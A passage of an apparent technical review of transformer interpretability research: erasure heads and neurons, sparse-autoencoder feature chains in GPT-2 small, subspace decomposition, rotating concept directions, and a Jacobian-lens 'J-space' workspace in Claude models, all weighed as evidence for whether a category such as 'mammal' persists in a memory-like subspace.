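This erasure causes the false readings from direct logit attribution mentioned earlier. With the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the layer-0 head appears under this method to help the model choose "bottom" over "top". But the head's apparent contribution was the same when it processed unrelated text, so it can't have been using the prompt. On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the layer-0 head's apparent contributions.

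The same result makes this a weaker example of memory management. If the head writes much the same thing regardless of the text, the later heads may be cancelling a constant rather than clearing old information. For "mammal", the ratio should therefore use differences, such as MLP0's output at "dog" minus its output at "sparrow", because subtraction removes any constant. Janiak and colleagues also stress that they studied one head in one model.

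Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, looked for something similar in single neurons by comparing their input and output weights across all layers of GPT-2 Medium (2019) and GPT-J (2021). In most layers, the output weights lined up best with input weights in the same layer, often those of the same neuron. Kearney had expected neurons to write mostly in directions that the next few layers read.

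Kearney calls a neuron an "erasure neuron" if it writes opposite to the direction it reads, and a "preserve neuron" if it writes along that direction. If the stream has 4 units along that direction, an erasure neuron might add −3 and leave 1, while a preserve neuron might add 2.

Kearney tested only a few of these neurons, all in layer 1 of GPT-2, on ordinary English text. Adding an erasure neuron's output brought the projections along its direction closer to zero and made them vary less. Preserve neurons spread the projections out. Without a preserve neuron, the MLP layer's output along that neuron's direction no longer followed the layer's input, and sometimes opposed it.

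These checks don't establish the purpose that the neurons' names suggest. The activation function in these models is close to zero for negative inputs, so an erasure neuron mostly cancels positive projections and leaves negative ones alone. It may only keep a signal from growing too large, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. Kearney suggests that the network has to erase information it no longer needs. Testing this would require showing that later components don't need the erased information.

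### Features that persist in GPT-2 small

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* traces sparse autoencoder features from layer to layer by switching off each feature in turn, recording how the features in the next layer's autoencoder change, and linking the strongest effects into chains. The text "Copyright (C" produced one chain about parentheses, two about words beginning with C, and one about acronyms. One chain ran through nearly the whole network, but none began at the embedding, and the author suspects that attention heads wrote the features. The graphs also show where a later layer suppresses a feature.

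The author concludes that the stream "looks like the working memory of a forward pass". To check each chain, the author switched off all its features on a new prompt. As a control, the author did the same with an equal number of other features in the same layers. This is how far the probability of the model's top answer fell, in percentage points:

| Chain | Probability before | Fall | Fall in the control |
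|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| C-words, first chain | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, second chain | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Acronyms | 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |

The parentheses and acronym chains pass this test, but the C-word chains do no better than the control. Keeping only the features in a chain and removing all others ruined the output, so the chains aren't complete circuits. Switching off the chains in random web text would ideally have had no effect, but it had some, apparently random.

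The study's most important limitation as a test for a memory-like subspace is that it uses a separate autoencoder for each layer. A chain shows that one feature causes another in the next layer, but the two features may point in different directions. The study is therefore evidence that information persists, but it doesn't test whether a fixed probe would detect it across layers.

### Channels and separate subspaces

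A subspace works like memory only if later components read from it. *Talking Heads* (Merullo et al.) describes low-rank channels between heads, which would suit a category well because "mammal" needs only one direction. To look for such a channel, a researcher can multiply the "mammal" direction by each later head's reading matrices and compare the length of the result with that for random directions. If the "mammal" result is much longer, the head could read the category, and patching can then show whether it does.

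Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided the whole residual stream at a layer into perpendicular subspaces without choosing any concepts beforehand. They reasoned that features which never occur together can share a subspace without much interference. For example, a token has only one previous token, so all the possible previous tokens can share a subspace. "Mammal", "bird" and "fish" also exclude one another, so this reasoning predicts one subspace for the class of an animal and a different one for "pet". It is less informative about "animal" and "mammal", which always occur together at "dog".

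The method learns a rotation of the stream that places each vector as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. If two subspaces still share a lot of information, the method merges them.

In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn patched one subspace at a time in five tests based on known circuits. They measured how concentrated the effects were on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all subspaces) to 1 (all in one). The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. At one layer, they found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, position and topic.

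They also tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on prompts that contradict what it has learned, such as the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model used its own knowledge, and a 64-dimensional one affected whether it copied the statement.

These results show that different kinds of information can occupy separate parts of the stream at the same layer, but not that a subspace stays the same from one layer to the next. The method also started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so it could easily miss one that represents only a few animal classes.

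### Directions that rotate

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) presents the clearest challenge to the idea of a fixed direction. It tracks 17 concepts through 29 models. The concepts include sentiment, certainty and deception, but no biological categories. Henry used about 250 pairs of texts per concept to compute a separate difference-of-means direction at each layer, using the last token of each text. He then compared the directions at the start and end of each concept allocation zone.

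The average cosine was only 0.285. Estimation error can't easily explain this, since directions estimated from two halves of the same data had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of the models. But Henry measured that agreement at the peak, and the estimates are probably noisier at the start of a zone. The result also depends on how the method divides the layers, because wider zones tend to give lower cosines.

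A low cosine can mean two very different things for a memory-like subspace. Suppose the difference between mammals and other animals at layer 5 is (3, 0). Here are two invented versions of layer 20:

| What happened | Difference at layer 20 | Cosine with layer 5 | Left along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later components added to it | (3, 10) | 0.29 | 3 |
| Later components moved it | (0.9, 3) | 0.29 | 0.9 |

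If later components only add to the difference, the layer-5 information is intact, and a fixed probe could still read it unless the noise along that direction had grown. If they move the difference away from that direction, 70% of the signal along it is gone. Henry's cosines can't distinguish these cases because they ignore length. They also ignore sign, so a complete reversal would count as no change. Measuring the unscaled difference along the old direction, together with its spread, would show which case holds.

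The direction seems to change less at the end of a zone. Its cosine there with the direction at the next layer averaged 0.83, excluding zones that end at the model's last layer. Henry did not measure whether the direction then lasts until the output.

An August 2026 revision also weakened the case for the settled directions. In 69% of cases, removing them just after a zone reduced the final separation more than removing directions at the peaks did. But compared with removing directions at other layers of similar depth, it reduced the separation more in only 53% of cases, which is no better than chance.

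### The J-space

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something more like a working memory in Anthropic's Claude models. A global workspace, in neuroscience, is a small store whose contents many processes in the brain can use. To look for one, they developed the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a small change in the stream on the final vectors at the same and later positions:

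$$J_\ell=E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

$J_\ell$ is an average over 1,000 prompts and many token positions. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per vocabulary entry. The lens vector for "mammal" is roughly the direction that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce "mammal", now or later.

At a given layer, the J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. It isn't a subspace in the usual sense, since there are more lens vectors than dimensions and together they may span the whole stream. The researchers make their swaps within the subspace spanned by two or three chosen lens vectors.

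Meaningful words appeared in the lens from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In this range, about 25 lens vectors were typically active at once. They explained at most 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what random vectors would explain.

The lens vectors could look empty in early layers just because the method fails there, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test without the lens. They blended the embeddings of two country names and tracked the resulting vector through the layers. In early layers, the vector changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% depth onward, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the mixture changed.

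They also found that the lens vectors have a similar geometry throughout most of the middle layers. But their similarity measure compares how the vectors relate to one another, so rotating them all together wouldn't change it. The direction for "mammal" can move while the words keep the same arrangement, so this isn't evidence that a fixed probe would work.

### Do later components use it?

The evidence that later components read these directions is much stronger. After the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" components changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

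The same swap can also change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

Gurnee and colleagues also built probes for the intermediate steps by averaging vectors, without using the lens. The J-space part of these probes accounted for about 10–15% of their variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also kept the relevant J-space components at their original values.

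The weights also show signs of broad use. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. The method selects directions by their effect on later computation, so this result is partly built in. The swaps are better evidence because their success also depends on later components treating the new content correctly.

To remove the J-space contents, the researchers removed the stream's projections onto the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. In the strongest version, which covered the most layers, accuracy on questions that required an unspoken reasoning step fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and picking the odd one out were nearly unaffected.

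Simple recall only partly survives the removal. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. But after the removal, the model scored below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. This result may differ from the multiple-choice results partly because multiple-choice questions already contain the answer. The removal covered only ten of the roughly 25 active vectors, so the abilities that survived might still depend on the others.

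### What outsiders have checked

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the results with their own theory of the brain's workspace. They call the work a landmark but note that the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. They also consider 25 concepts a lot, since people hold about three or four items in working memory. Later tests suggested that many of the 25 are related words for the same thing. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present across the layers, and one or two at any single layer.

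Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation, and it is not a replication. They discussed drafts with one of the researchers, who added some experiments partly in response.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top. The article independently reproduces the readout on one prompt in an open model, but not the swaps or the removal. Ranking first for three layers doesn't look much like long-term storage, although "spiders" could have remained in the stream at a lower rank.

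### Does "mammal" enter the J-space?

The category probably becomes readable at the token "dog" before the J-space begins. In Bogdan's study of Llama, features of everyday objects were most readable in the first quarter of the layers. If Claude is similar, an early MLP layer writes the category first, and later components may or may not copy it into the J-space.

Some information enters the J-space even when the prompt contains no question about it. When Claude read a list that began with "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after that first word. After eight animals, it mostly showed animal words, including some that weren't yet on the list. A single colour word displaced most of them. This is the closest test to "mammal", but the J-space seems to have represented the category through its members rather than its name. The list format also draws attention to what the words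 have in common, unlike a sentence such as "The dog slept".

Other information enters only when the task requires it. When Claude continued a text with an adjective, the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens, but it did when the question was about the part of speech.

Information may be present but unused. The lens showed "Spanish" whenever Claude read a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer about which language the passage was in, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish.

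"Mammal" could follow any of these patterns. I'd guess from the other tasks that the model needs it in the subspace for unspoken reasoning, as in "The body covering of the class of animals that dogs belong to is", but not for continuing a story about a dog. A direct test would put the same sentence about a bat after different questions and compare the lens ranks of "mammal" and "bird" at the word "bat". Swapping the two lens components would then show which answers depend on them. Anthropic has released code for the lens, so researchers can try this on open models if both words are single tokens.

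### What researchers have tested for categories

Most of the evidence for a memory-like subspace concerns other content.

| Prediction | Taxonomic categories | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed probe works across layers | No known direct test | Henry found rotating directions but didn't test fixed probes |
| Several components add to the same direction | No known test | Several MLP layers in Pythia seem to amplify an athlete's sport |
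| Other writes interfere little | No known test | Janiak and colleagues and Kearney found components that cancel earlier content |
| Later components read it | Partly tested, through edits that change the model's answers | Gurnee and colleagues changed answers by swapping unspoken words |

Two studies edited representations of taxonomic categories. Sakata and colleagues edited every layer at once, and Rodriguez and colleagues swapped a relation between two nouns. Neither tested whether the same "mammal" direction works at different layers.

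Of the missing tests, the fixed-probe test is the easiest to run. Researchers who train one probe per layer already have all the vectors they need, and only have to test each probe at the other layers.
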